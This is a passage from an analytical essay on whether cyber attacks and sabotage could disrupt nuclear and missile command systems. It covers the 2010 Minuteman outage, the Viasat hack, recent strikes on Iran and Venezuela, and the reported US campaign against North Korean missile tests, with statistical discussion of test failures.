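An attacker has almost no chance of guessing the codes if they are random. A code of eight letters and digits, for example, has about 2.8 trillion possible values, and a crew would become suspicious after a few wrong ones. The attacker would have to steal the codes from the people or machines that produce and distribute them. Spies have stolen comparable secrets. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years until his arrest in 1985, although those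 keys protected naval messages and did not authorize launches.

*Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a *New York Times* article by former American missile launch officer Bruce Blair that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, describes a security gap the Pentagon found in the mid-1990s. It could have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic, and transmit a false order. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would accept an unexpected launch order only if a second source confirmed it.

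Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials, and he does not say that anyone exploited the gap. An intruder who controlled the transmitter could have blocked its messages immediately, but would still have needed valid codes to forge one. The Navy's response suggests that it did not want to rely on the codes alone. However, the extra check means that an attacker who cuts off the second source could delay a genuine order.

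A forger might bypass the crew by attacking the link between a launch centre and its missiles. Blair writes that American Minuteman missiles fire as soon as they receive a short stream of computer code, regardless of who sent it. Nobody at the missile compares the message with a sealed card, so the link's security depends on encryption and on the rule that one crew cannot launch alone.

A false order to stand down would help an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation, as would a stream of bad messages that made crews doubt a real launch order. None of the six smaller nuclear states has said publicly whether its crews check an order to stand down as strictly as an order to launch. A false launch order would not help this attacker, but it might suit a third party that wanted two other states to fight. Blair says nobody knows whether a foreign agent could launch one country's missiles at another.

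### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of America's land-based missiles, for about 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) traced the fault to the underground cable system that connects the launch centres to the silos.

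The squadron's five launch centres share a network and take turns to query each missile electronically about its condition. An Air Force spokesman said that one centre had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews isolated the problem, moved control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, then reconnected all but one of the others. Guards took several hours to check all the silos for intruders.

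Officials found no sign of an attack, and Blair attributes the fault to a badly installed circuit card. The Air Force said the outage never significantly affected the squadron's wartime capability, because an airborne launch centre could have fired the missiles. Blair says the underground crews could neither have launched them nor have told whether an enemy was trying to. Both accounts can be true, since the airborne launch centre does not depend on the underground crews. But the Air Force did not activate its backups that day, so the outage did not test them.

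John Noonan, a former officer at the base, told a panel that he saw "a very serious reliability issue", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In about 300 day-long shifts, he had seen a crew lose contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times.

The outage is good evidence that one faulty part can disrupt a link that five launch centres share, even though the centres are meant to back each other up. Similar faults had occurred at the two other American missile bases in the late 1990s. The outage is not evidence that an outsider could cause such a fault, keep crews from fixing it within an hour or stop the aircraft as well.

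President Obama had investigators look for similar weaknesses. According to Blair, they found that internet connections at the silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. This vulnerability is more worrying than the outage, but Blair's sources were unnamed officials.

### The attack on Viasat

An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) describes software that wiped the customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network that manages the modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote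 data the modems needed to connect. Tens of thousands of modems went offline, many within about 45 minutes.

The attackers did not damage the satellite. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat found it quicker to replace many of them and shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks. Outside Ukraine, the attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 German wind turbines, though they kept turning. It did not affect government customers whose service Viasat managed directly.

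The effect on Ukraine's armed forces is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, soon afterwards described a "really huge loss in communications". Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* reports that he later said satellite links were only a backup and the landlines the forces mainly relied on kept working. Critics replied that landlines can't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military countered that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much.

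Jamming probably did more harm than the Viasat attack. A Ukrainian tank commander said it had "completely paralyzed" military communications, and some officers had to travel to their troops to give orders. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that traditional jamming gave Russia a tactical advantage in the battle for Kyiv. It considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the Viasat attack had a military effect.

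The Viasat attack shows that an intruder can disable thousands of terminals at a chosen time without touching the satellite, so any state whose launchers receive orders through centrally managed terminals may face a similar risk. But the affected network served ordinary consumers, and its security may have been much weaker than that of a nuclear command network. Ukraine also had other ways to communicate, and it replaced the service with a better one. A former cyber operator quoted in Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace* thinks the attack deprived Russia of a valuable source of intelligence and pushed Ukraine towards Starlink, which Russian spies could not access.

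Russia later suffered more from losing a satellite service. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory* describes an American assessment that Russian command and control suffered in 2026 when Ukrainian officials disabled thousands of Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using illegally. This helped Ukraine retake around 400 square kilometres. Whoever controls a foreign service may be able to cut off an army that relies on it, without breaking into that army's own systems.

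### Midnight Hammer and Absolute Resolve

In June 2025, American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had supported the operation, but DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* reports that the Pentagon gave no details.

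Several anonymous officials later gave a fuller account in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). They said a cyber attack on a military system connected to the three sites had helped prevent Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the bombers. The operators attacked one point on the network, which was easier than breaking into a system inside a fortified site. The officials would not name the device. If the account is accurate, protecting a bunker's own computers is not enough when the bunker depends on equipment outside it.

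Iran had other reasons for not firing. The bombers were hard to detect on radar, other aircraft acted as decoys, and Israel had been bombing Iranian air defences since the start of its war with Iran that month. Nobody outside the two governments can tell how much the cyber attack added. Iran still retaliated at the end of the war by firing 14 ballistic missiles at the American air base at al Udeid in Qatar. The officials described an attack on air defences, which differs from blocking an order to launch.

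Absolute Resolve was the American raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026. Caine said that Cyber Command and other forces "layered" effects to open a path for the helicopters. *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) reports that President Trump claimed credit for a blackout in the capital, Caracas, attributing it to "a certain expertise that we have". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'* cites a *New York Times* report that cyber attacks hit the power grid, disabled radars and disrupted radios.

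The raid also involved specialized jamming aircraft, which can blind a radar or drown out a radio without any hacking. Trump also mentioned a secret weapon called "the Discombobulator", which officials did not explain. The claim of a cyber attack on the grid has better support than those about radars and radios, because Trump acknowledged causing the blackout, though the grid was already in poor condition. WiredGov's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* (2026), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that Venezuela had weak cyber capabilities and that the raid was short and limited. Venezuela also had no long-range missile force that could have struck back, so the raid did not test whether a cyber attack could block a launch order.

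### The opening of Epic Fury

Iran did have such a force when the United States and Israel attacked it again on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign was called Epic Fury. Two days later, according to a transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers" and said their operations had left Iran without the ability to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". Later in the briefing, he said American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles.

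Caine did not name any network that the cyber operations disrupted. The most specific reports concern mobile phones near the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom an Israeli air strike killed that morning. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that attackers disrupted the local phone network to stop warnings from reaching his guards. Callers would have heard busy signals, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*. Israel had spent years gaining access to Tehran's phone networks and traffic cameras.

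If the report is correct, attackers blocked a particular set of messages at the moment a strike depended on blocking them. That is closer to an attack on a launch order than anything Stuxnet is known to have done. But the attackers only had to block civilian phones in one small area for a short time. A military commander sending a launch order would probably have other channels.

Bombing caused much of the remaining disruption. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026) describes strikes on the headquarters of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls Iran's ballistic missiles. It lists the defence minister and the head of the IRGC among those killed on the first day. Killing commanders also stops orders, so outsiders can't attribute every silence to hackers. According to Iran International (2026), the Israeli military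 said in April that Iranian commanders had moved into mobile command posts because earlier strikes had made their fixed sites unusable.

Iran's government also shut down most of the country's internet about four hours into the war. The Institute for the Study of War thought the main aim was to stop people from organizing protests. The government had cut access during the June 2025 war too, and The Record's *Iran curbs internet access to ward off Israel's cyberattacks* quotes officials who said they did so to protect the network. Williams points out that such shutdowns can hide whether the government or an attacker caused a particular failure.

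In any case, the shutdown is poor evidence about Iran's ability to send military orders. DW cites reports that more than 50,000 SIM cards were exempt from the restrictions, so many officials and supporters apparently remained online. Military commanders may also have had separate links. In June 2025 Khamenei had stopped using electronic communications and passed messages to commanders through a trusted aide, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by The Jerusalem Post. This would have slowed his orders, but a hacker could not have intercepted them on a network.

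Williams cites a maritime intelligence firm that recorded 1,100 cases of GPS jamming or false GPS signals around the Gulf in a few days. Nobody had established who was responsible. GPS interference can mislead ships and aircraft, but it does not block a launch order sent by cable or radio.

Uren argues that the attackers' cyber advantage was very useful for a surprise attack but lasted only a few hours. Bombing changes people's routines and drives leaders into shelters, which makes earlier surveillance less useful, and a government under severe cyber attack may disconnect its own networks. Former cyber operators told Breaking Defense that attackers usually lose their access once they use it to break something. A few hours might be enough against a state that plans to launch on warning, but not against one that can wait.

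### How many missiles Iran fired

Published launch counts vary widely. The Institute for the Study of War used an Israeli military correspondent's figure for the first day. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, combined government statements for the first four days. The Jerusalem Post (2026) published a daily table with much higher numbers. *The Missile That Wasn't Destroyed* (Unmitigated Wisdom, 2026), by an anonymous author, has the longest count but is the weakest source of the four.

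| Period | Ballistic missiles fired | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | About 170 | Institute for the Study of War |
| 28 February | 480 | The Jerusalem Post |
| First four days | More than 500 | CSIS |
| First four days | 1,750 | The Jerusalem Post |
| First 38 days | More than 1,725 | Unmitigated Wisdom |

The *Jerusalem Post* figures are hard to reconcile with the others. Its total for four days is more than three times the CSIS figure and slightly exceeds the anonymous author's total for 38 days. The lower numbers are more plausible because they roughly agree with each other and match the official percentages. *Number of Iranian ballistic missiles fired plunges* (Carnahan, 2026) reports that Caine said on 4 March that daily launches had fallen 86% since the first day. From 170, that would leave about 24 a day. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*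 (Heinrichs, 2026) cites a US military figure for missiles and drones, a fall of more than 90% by 25 March. The anonymous author's count for about that date is 18.6 ballistic missiles a day, nearly 90% below 170.

Launches continued, and at times they rose again. Kuwait reported a new increase on the fifteenth day, and the anonymous count shows another in late March. *The Iranian Armed Forces and the Third Gulf War* (Giustozzi, 2026) cites a CNN report of 3 April that US intelligence believed Iran still had significant capacity to launch missiles.

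Whether Caine's claim that Iran could not respond effectively is true depends on what "effectively" means. Iran fired about 170 missiles at targets in several countries on the first day. But the Institute for the Study of War noted that Iran reportedly fired only two to four missiles in each barrage at Israel, which made them easier to intercept than a large salvo. The institute took this as a sign that the attacks on Iran were disrupting its retaliation. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Iran coordinated its fire poorly, but contradicts any suggestion that it could not order or carry out launches.

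Even the poor coordination may have had little to do with cyber attacks. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, from an American institute that favors close military ties with Israel, identifies launchers as the main limit on Iran's attacks and estimates that Iran lost about 75% of them. Israel said it had disabled 70% by the sixteenth day. With few launchers left, Iran had to fire fewer missiles at a time and wait longer between attacks. CSIS adds that Iran may have been saving missiles, and that the killing of its leaders may have contributed to the early drop in launches. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* that those killings had probably weakened coordination. None of these sources isolates any effect of cyber operations.

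### Orders given in advance

Iran's continued launches could mean either that its communications still worked or that its units did not need new orders. On 1 March its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* quotes both Araghchi and Sascha Bruchmann, a military analyst who thought the continuing attacks meant that the command system was still functioning.

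Other evidence supports Araghchi's account that authority had moved down the ranks. Senior sources quoted in Samaa TV's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead* said that the IRGC had expected attacks on its leaders and delegated authority before the strikes. The Insider's *Managing chaos* (2026) describes prewar IRGC protocols for decentralized action. An analyst quoted by The Jerusalem Post said that the IRGC had planned for decentralization for nearly 20 years, after watching Iraq's army collapse in 2003.

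It is less certain that this plan covered ballistic missiles. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) describes 31 provincial commands, each with its own missiles and drones and authority to act without real-time orders. But the plan was originally designed to help provinces resist an invasion. *Constrained Shield* (2026), from the NESA Center, a US Defense Department institute, places the ballistic missiles under the IRGC's Aerospace Force, which is separate from the provincial commands. The Aerospace Force may have had its own instructions. Geopolitical Futures' *An Early Military Analysis of the Iran Operation* infers from the speed of Iran's response that missile units did not depend entirely on real-time orders from the centre, but a surviving commander with a working radio could also have ordered a quick response.

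Iran's mistaken strikes on Turkish and Omani territory may be better evidence. Mohan cites Araghchi's explanation that they came from units that "could not be reached directly" by Tehran at the time. If that was true, some units had lost contact and fired anyway. But Araghchi had a strong reason to blame isolated units, because Iran did not want a war with Turkey, a member of NATO. His account is plausible, but no public record shows what orders the crews had.

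Advance authority seems to have kept launches going but made them less coordinated. Mohan quotes an assessment that Iran moved "from coordinated salvos to sporadic launches" as the war went on. Colin Clarke, director of the Soufan Center, a New York research group, told RFE/RL that scattered units were harder to destroy but would have less impact because they could not concentrate their fire. Concentrated fire matters greatly for conventional missiles, which often need large salvos to get through defences, and much less for nuclear ones.

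### Why these wars are imperfect tests

Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons. Iran could lose most of its launchers and still fire conventional missiles for weeks, but each missile did limited damage. On the first day at least two reached Israeli cities, and the one that hit Tel Aviv reportedly killed one person and wounded 21. A nuclear warhead on either could have killed tens of thousands. Cutting launches by 86% might therefore count as a success against conventional missiles, but the remaining launches might still be catastrophic if the missiles were nuclear.

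The comparison could also make nuclear forces look harder to stop than they are. A unit with conventional missiles ready on its launchers may need only general instructions to fire. A nuclear unit may first need a warhead from a depot and a code to unlock it, so a communications failure that did not stop an Iranian unit could stop a nuclear one. Mohan notes that India and Pakistan both keep nuclear authority highly centralized. Pakistan created a command in August 2025 to bring its conventional missiles under more central control as well. Iran's experience is therefore more relevant to a nuclear state that has delegated launch authority than to one that has kept it centralized.

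Each of the three operations also combined several kinds of attack against a weaker opponent, at a time the attackers chose. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy scholar, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were close to ideal cases for using cyber operations to support conventional forces, and warned against drawing conclusions from them about an opponent such as China. The same caution applies to Britain or France, which probably have better-protected networks and keep submarines at sea.

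Very little is publicly known about AI's role in these operations. Williams mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude helped the US military select targets in Epic Fury, but choosing what to bomb is a different task from breaking into a communications network. American officials have not said whether AI helped to find or exploit weaknesses in Iranian or Venezuelan systems. The three operations are therefore evidence of what a strong state can do with years of access and a large air force, but they don't show how much AI would add.

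## Sabotaging missiles: the reported campaign against North Korea

A launch order that reaches a willing crew still achieves nothing if the missile fails. American officials use the term "left of launch" for stopping a missile before launch, including by cyber attack, electronic attack and sabotage of parts. The best-known example is a campaign against North Korean missile tests, which journalists described in 2017 and the United States has never confirmed.

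### What Sanger and Broad reported

David Sanger and William Broad first reported the campaign in the *New York Times* in March 2017, in an article the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017). They wrote that in early 2014 President Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme, hoping to ruin test launches in their first seconds. He was disappointed with ordinary missile defence, on which the United States had spent $300 billion since the 1950s. Its interceptors in Alaska and California had failed 56% of their flight tests, even under near-perfect conditions.

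The newspaper published little about methods because it had agreed to withhold details after talks with intelligence officials. It mentioned efforts to remotely manipulate data inside the missile systems. It also noted that in 2013 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had publicly listed "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack" (such things as malware, lasers and jamming) as new ways of dealing with missiles. An older programme, under President George W. Bush, had slipped defective parts into the supply chain for North Korean missiles. The reported campaign may therefore have combined several very different techniques, and an argument against one does not necessarily count against the others.

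Sanger and Broad's main evidence was the test record. After Obama's order, many North Korean missiles exploded, veered off course or broke up in the air. The Musudan, a truck-carried missile that might be able to reach the American base on Guam, had the worst record, failing in seven of its eight launches in 2016 (88%). The Soviet missile from which it derives, the submarine-launched R-27, had failed only 13% of the time. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* credits this comparison to the *Times* investigation, and many later articles repeated it.

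*Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, the reporters' follow-up that April in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, added an argument about timing. Missile programmes usually fail often at first and improve as the engineers gain experience, but North Korea's failures multiplied after it had made reliable missiles from the 1980s into the 2000s.

Sanger and Broad's reporting was more careful than many of the articles that followed. They included experts' view that bad manufacturing, disgruntled insiders or incompetence could explain the failures, and they concluded that the United States still could not effectively counter the North Korean programme. Sanger's account of the reporting, *A Eureka Moment for Two Times Reporters* (The New York Times, 2017), mentions "plenty of evidence that North Korea was a target". He wrote that the hard part was finding out whether the attacks had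 caused the failures.

### Could anyone have hacked a Musudan?

Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, replied within days that this was improbable. Markus Schiller is a rocket engineer, and Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute. Their first point was that a hacker needs software to attack. North Korea's Scud and Nodong missiles steer by a mechanical system close to the one in the German V-2 of the Second World War, so they have no code to alter. If the Musudan kept the R-27's guidance, it used Soviet equipment from the 1960s that was probably mechanical as well.

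Schiller and Hayes allowed that the Musudan might instead have a modern guidance computer. An attacker would then have to identify its software, understand it well enough to write compatible code, and get that code into the missile unnoticed. They doubted that the United States could do any of this, because a missile has no internet connection and North Korea had skilled hackers of its own and had read about Stuxnet. The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Hacking North Korea's Missiles?* (2017) summarizes a similar argument from John Schilling, an engineer who analyzes North Korean missiles for 38 North, that the missile connects only to its launch control centre and loses that connection at launch.

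This is a strong argument against the idea that someone in America took over a missile's guidance computer, but a weaker one against sabotage in general. A gyroscope can be faulty without containing any code, and Schiller and Hayes say that North Korea had to buy many guidance parts abroad, though they thought the United States had little chance of identifying and tampering with those parts. Schilling, who was also sceptical about cyber attacks, told reporters that imported parts would be an easier target than the missiles.

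According to 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016), the failed Musudans exploded on takeoff or shortly afterwards. That suggests a problem with the engine, fuel system or structure more than with the steering. Either a sabotaged part or careless welding could have caused such a problem.

### The odds of seven failures in eight

If every Musudan had the same natural chance of failing, *p*, and no launch affected any other, the chance of at least seven failures in eight launches would be 8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸. The first term is the chance that exactly one missile succeeds, which can happen in eight ways, and the second is the chance that all eight fail.

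| Natural failure rate | Chance of at least 7 failures in 8 | Chance of at least 5 failures in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | About 4 in a million | About 2 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 70% | 26% | 42% |

The right-hand column is included because some of the eight missiles may not have been Musudans. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)* lists the last two launches, in October 2016, as unconfirmed. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *N. Korea's failed missile tests could have involved KN-08* reports that Jeffrey Lewis, a missile analyst, noticed that these launches had left much larger burn marks than earlier Musudan tests. He thought the missile might have been a larger one, still in development. Excluding those two launches, the Musudan failed in five of six tests.

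The Musudan's record is almost impossible to attribute to bad luck if its natural failure rate was 13%, but unremarkable if the rate was 70%. The argument depends on which rate to expect from a new North Korean missile, and the Soviet figure is a poor guide. North Korea had lengthened the R-27's fuel tanks by two or three metres. 38 North simulated the change and found that it made the missile less stable and probably much less reliable. The R-27 was also protected inside a submarine's launch tube, while the Musudan had to withstand being driven around on a truck.

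Early American rockets are a better comparison. In *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (2017), Lewis argued that North Korea's missiles were failing because it was developing many new types at once. He pointed out that nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone failed, although it later became dependable enough to be nicknamed "Old Reliable". The Vanguard succeeded only once in six launches at roughly monthly intervals, nearly the same record as the Musudan's. The *Times* follow-up put the failure rate of developmental flights at 5% to 10%, which may be typical of experienced rocket makers but not of the first flights of a redesigned missile in a poor country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Missile Launch Activity* puts the failure rate of all North Korean launches up to 1994 at roughly 50%.

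### Why repeated faults distort the odds

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which the Musudan tests were not. 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016) explains that engineers need at least several months to find out why a rocket failed and correct the fault, and that North Korea had usually taken that long. In 2016 it launched Musudans on 15 April, 27 April, 28 April and 30 May. If the first missile failed because of a design fault, the next three very probably had the same fault, and the four failures might then count as only one independent result.

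A made-up example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose there was a one-in-four chance that the Musudan's design had a serious fault that would destroy 90% of the missiles, and that without the fault the missile would fail 13% of the time, like its Soviet ancestor. The average failure rate would be about 32%. If the eight launches were independent, seven or more would fail in only about one in 500 series of tests. But because all eight missiles share the fault or all lack it, the chance is about one in five, roughly a hundred times higher.

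The one success, on 21 June, does not settle whether there was such a fault. North Korea fired two missiles that day, two hours apart. The first broke up after about 150 kilometres, and the second flew 400 kilometres. Nobody could have diagnosed and repaired the first missile's fault in two hours. 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) compared firing again without a repair to tossing a coin until it lands the right way. Even North Korea could not tell from the result whether the Musudan was a good missile that had been unlucky or a bad one that had worked once.

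The Musudan's failures are also weaker evidence of sabotage because of how the missile came to attention. Sanger and Broad began their investigation because North Korea's advanced missiles seemed to be failing too often, and the Musudan had the most striking record. Among many types of missile, the one with the most failures will look suspicious even if nobody has sabotaged it. In the full version of his article, Lewis counted every North Korean launch from 2014 to April 2017. Of 66 missiles, 51 had succeeded, and most of the 15 failures involved four new systems. The older Scuds and Nodongs, which North Korea would rely on to attack South Korea and Japan, worked well.

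That is an overall failure rate of 23%, the same as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's estimate for 1994 to 2011. The comparison is rough, because the mix of missiles changed and many old Scuds could hide frequent failures among the new designs. But it does not suggest that a campaign was defeating North Korean missiles in general.

The Musudan's test record is still some evidence of sabotage. If sabotage raised the failure rate to 87.5%, the value that best fits the results, exactly seven failures in eight tests would happen 39% of the time, compared with 20% at a natural failure rate of 70% and 3% at a natural rate of 50%. The results should therefore multiply the odds of sabotage by about two to 13, and by less once shared faults are allowed for. That could justify more confidence for someone who already had good reason to suspect sabotage, such as the reported presidential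 order, but not for someone relying on the failures alone.

Secret information might not help much either. The *Times* follow-up reported that even inside US Cyber Command and the NSA, which ran the operation, it was nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any particular launch to fail, because the wreckage was in pieces at the bottom of the sea.

The record could also conceal successful sabotage. An attacker who corrupted the measurements that a test missile sends back to its engineers, or who caused a test to be called off, would slow the programme without destroying anything, so the sabotage would not appear in a count of explosions.

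### "Mixed" success and the missiles that followed

The journalist Bob Woodward gave a second account of the campaign in his 2018 book *Fear*. According to O'Donnell's *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed*, Woodward reported cyber attacks on the "command, control, telemetry and guidance systems" of North Korean missiles before and during test launches, with a success rate that was "mixed". His account supports the claim that the operation existed, but it is not fully independent of Sanger and Broad's, because both relied on unnamed sources and may share some of them. "Mixed" could describe almost any result between a few lucky successes and a real obstacle. C4ISRNET (2018), citing the same book, reports that officials worried about wider effects because North Korea's internet connections ran through China.

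Any delay the campaign caused to North Korea's long-range missiles ended soon after the story appeared. Two more tests failed in April 2017. In May a new intermediate-range missile, the Hwasong-12, climbed to about 2,100 kilometres and landed in the Sea of Japan, apparently where North Korea had aimed it. An intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, flew that July. Advocates of the sabotage had told Sanger and Broad that it had delayed such a capability by several years.

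Michael Elleman, a missile engineer, attributed this sudden progress to a powerful engine that North Korea had acquired from a foreign source. Pollack replied in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that Elleman's analysis and a related *Times* article contained crucial mistakes. Wherever the engine came from, North Korea got past its troubles with the Musudan partly by moving on to other missiles. Sabotage aimed at one missile design can lose its value when the country switches to another, just as changes at Natanz would have made Stuxnet's pressure attack useless.

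North Korea's later missiles have a much better record. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates a failure rate of roughly 15% for 2011 to 2023, even though that period includes the year of repeated Musudan failures. *N. Korea conducts ICBM test ahead of U.S. presidential election* (Yoon Sang-ho, 2024) describes a solid-fuel missile that flew for 86 minutes and reached an altitude of over 7,000 kilometres. On a normal path it could have travelled about 16,000 kilometres, far enough to hit any part of the mainland United States. Testing continued through 2026. A South Korean missile expert quoted in *North Korea fires unidentified projectile towards sea off its east coast* (The Straits Times, 2026) thought the pace might mean North Korea was preparing for mass production.

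None of this proves that the campaign failed. North Korea might have developed its missiles sooner without it, and the public doesn't know whether the United States continued it.

### Spoiling a test and stopping an attack

Even a very successful campaign against missile tests would be weak evidence that an attacker could stop a nuclear strike. Good Authority's *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (2017), by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, distinguishes preventive sabotage, which slows a weapons programme, from a pre-emptive attack on the systems a state is about to use. A test usually involves one or two missiles, often of an immature design, and the attacker can try again later. In a war, the target state would fire its proven missiles from launchers scattered around the country.

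The two aims also conflict, because a fault that ruins tests gives engineers a reason to look for it. In October 2016, after the last of the Musudan failures, Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging his missiles, and the *Times* follow-up described a hunt for spies. An attacker who wanted to disable missiles in a war would have to leave the tests alone, and then could not check whether the sabotage worked.

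An attacker would also struggle to stop every missile if North Korea fired many. Suppose, generously, that American sabotage caused all of the Musudan's failures and could stop seven missiles in eight during a war. If North Korea fired ten and each failed independently, there would still be a 74% chance that at least one worked. An attacker would do better to aim for a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables all ten. That would require the missiles' failures to be linked, which is also what makes the Musudan's record so hard to interpret.

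Different parts of a missile system would give an attacker different opportunities.

**Launch electronics** check the missile, load its target data and start the engines. They have to connect to something outside the missile, at least while the crew prepares it, which gives an intruder a possible way in. Several missiles often share them, but spare launch equipment, or a second crew with its own, limits the damage. With mobile launchers, an attacker would probably have to tamper with each vehicle separately, or with something all of them use, such as a maintenance computer.

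If an attacker sabotages a missile's **guidance**, the missile leaves normally and its owner may not notice a problem until it lands in the wrong place. A small error matters less for a nuclear warhead aimed at a city than for one aimed at a missile silo, so the attacker would need to cause a large error or a complete breakdown. Schiller and Hayes's point about mechanical guidance is weaker for newer missiles, so a state that modernizes may lose some of the protection of old equipment. North Korea now claims to have manoeuvring warheads and to have tested a missile that releases several warheads at separate targets. Both almost certainly require computers, and AI could help a spy agency analyze the computers' software.

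To launch a missile, a submarine's crew needs an accurate position, a fire-control computer that turns it into instructions for the missile, and power and gas pressure to push the missile out of its tube. A fault in any of these could disable all the submarine's missiles at once, which matters greatly to Britain because it may have only one boat on patrol. An intruder has almost no way to reach these systems at sea, but has a better opportunity in port, where engineers bring equipment, software and test devices aboard.

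Britain's test failures show how hard it would be for the country to tell sabotage from accident. Two consecutive British launches of the Trident missile failed, in 2016 and 2024, although American and British submarines have fired the same missile successfully more than 190 times. Even if one launch in 20 failed, the chance of two failures in a row would be only 1 in 400. No public evidence suggests that anyone sabotaged either missile. The two failures could be a coincidence, and Britain tests too rarely to learn much from its results.

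**Warheads** contain their own locks, sensors and firing circuits. If an attacker disabled these, the missile could fly normally and the warhead still fail to explode. Warheads are probably the hardest part to reach, since they are sealed and have few outside connections. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are also thought to keep most or all of theirs in storage. But a fault could stay hidden for years, because states rarely or never test a complete weapon by exploding it. North Korea last did so in 2017. In the 1960s, the United States discovered that a safety device in the W47, the warhead on its Polaris submarine missiles, could jam without any tampering, and engineers feared that a large share of the warheads would not explode. No public account describes a foreign state successfully sabotaging a nuclear warhead, though neither side would have much reason to publish one.

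### Sabotage through suppliers

A saboteur who tampers with a part before it reaches the customer can avoid most of the obstacles that Schiller and Hayes described. The customer then installs the part, which need not contain software. One bad batch could also affect many missiles.

Iran is the main reported example of sabotage through defective parts. Sanger and Broad mentioned in their 2017 story that the United States had used such parts against Iran for years. In February 2019 they reported in the *Times* that the Trump administration had sped up a secret programme to slip faulty parts and materials into the supply chains for Iran's missiles and rockets. About two-thirds of Iran's attempts to put satellites in orbit over the previous 11 years had failed. As with the Musudan, sabotage may not explain these failures, because Iran, like North Korea, was building new rockets with limited experience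 and money.

In August 2023, Iranian state television said the authorities had found foreign-made connectors, bought for use in missiles, that saboteurs had altered so that they could damage or blow up the weapons. It blamed Israel, which did not comment. If the story is true, Iran caught at least one attempt. Any faulty parts it missed did not stop it from firing about 170 ballistic missiles on the first day of the war in 2026.

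Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, in September 2024 is far better documented. Hezbollah had bought thousands of pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the pagers and supplied them through companies it had set up. On 17 September the pagers exploded across Lebanon at almost the same time, and booby-trapped walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

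The pager attack on Hezbollah showed that a state can get thousands of altered devices into a secretive organization, leave them there for months or longer, and set them off when it chooses. Stuxnet had not needed to be set off at a chosen moment. Hezbollah had chosen pagers as a safer, simpler technology, so avoiding computers is not enough if the enemy controls the supplier.

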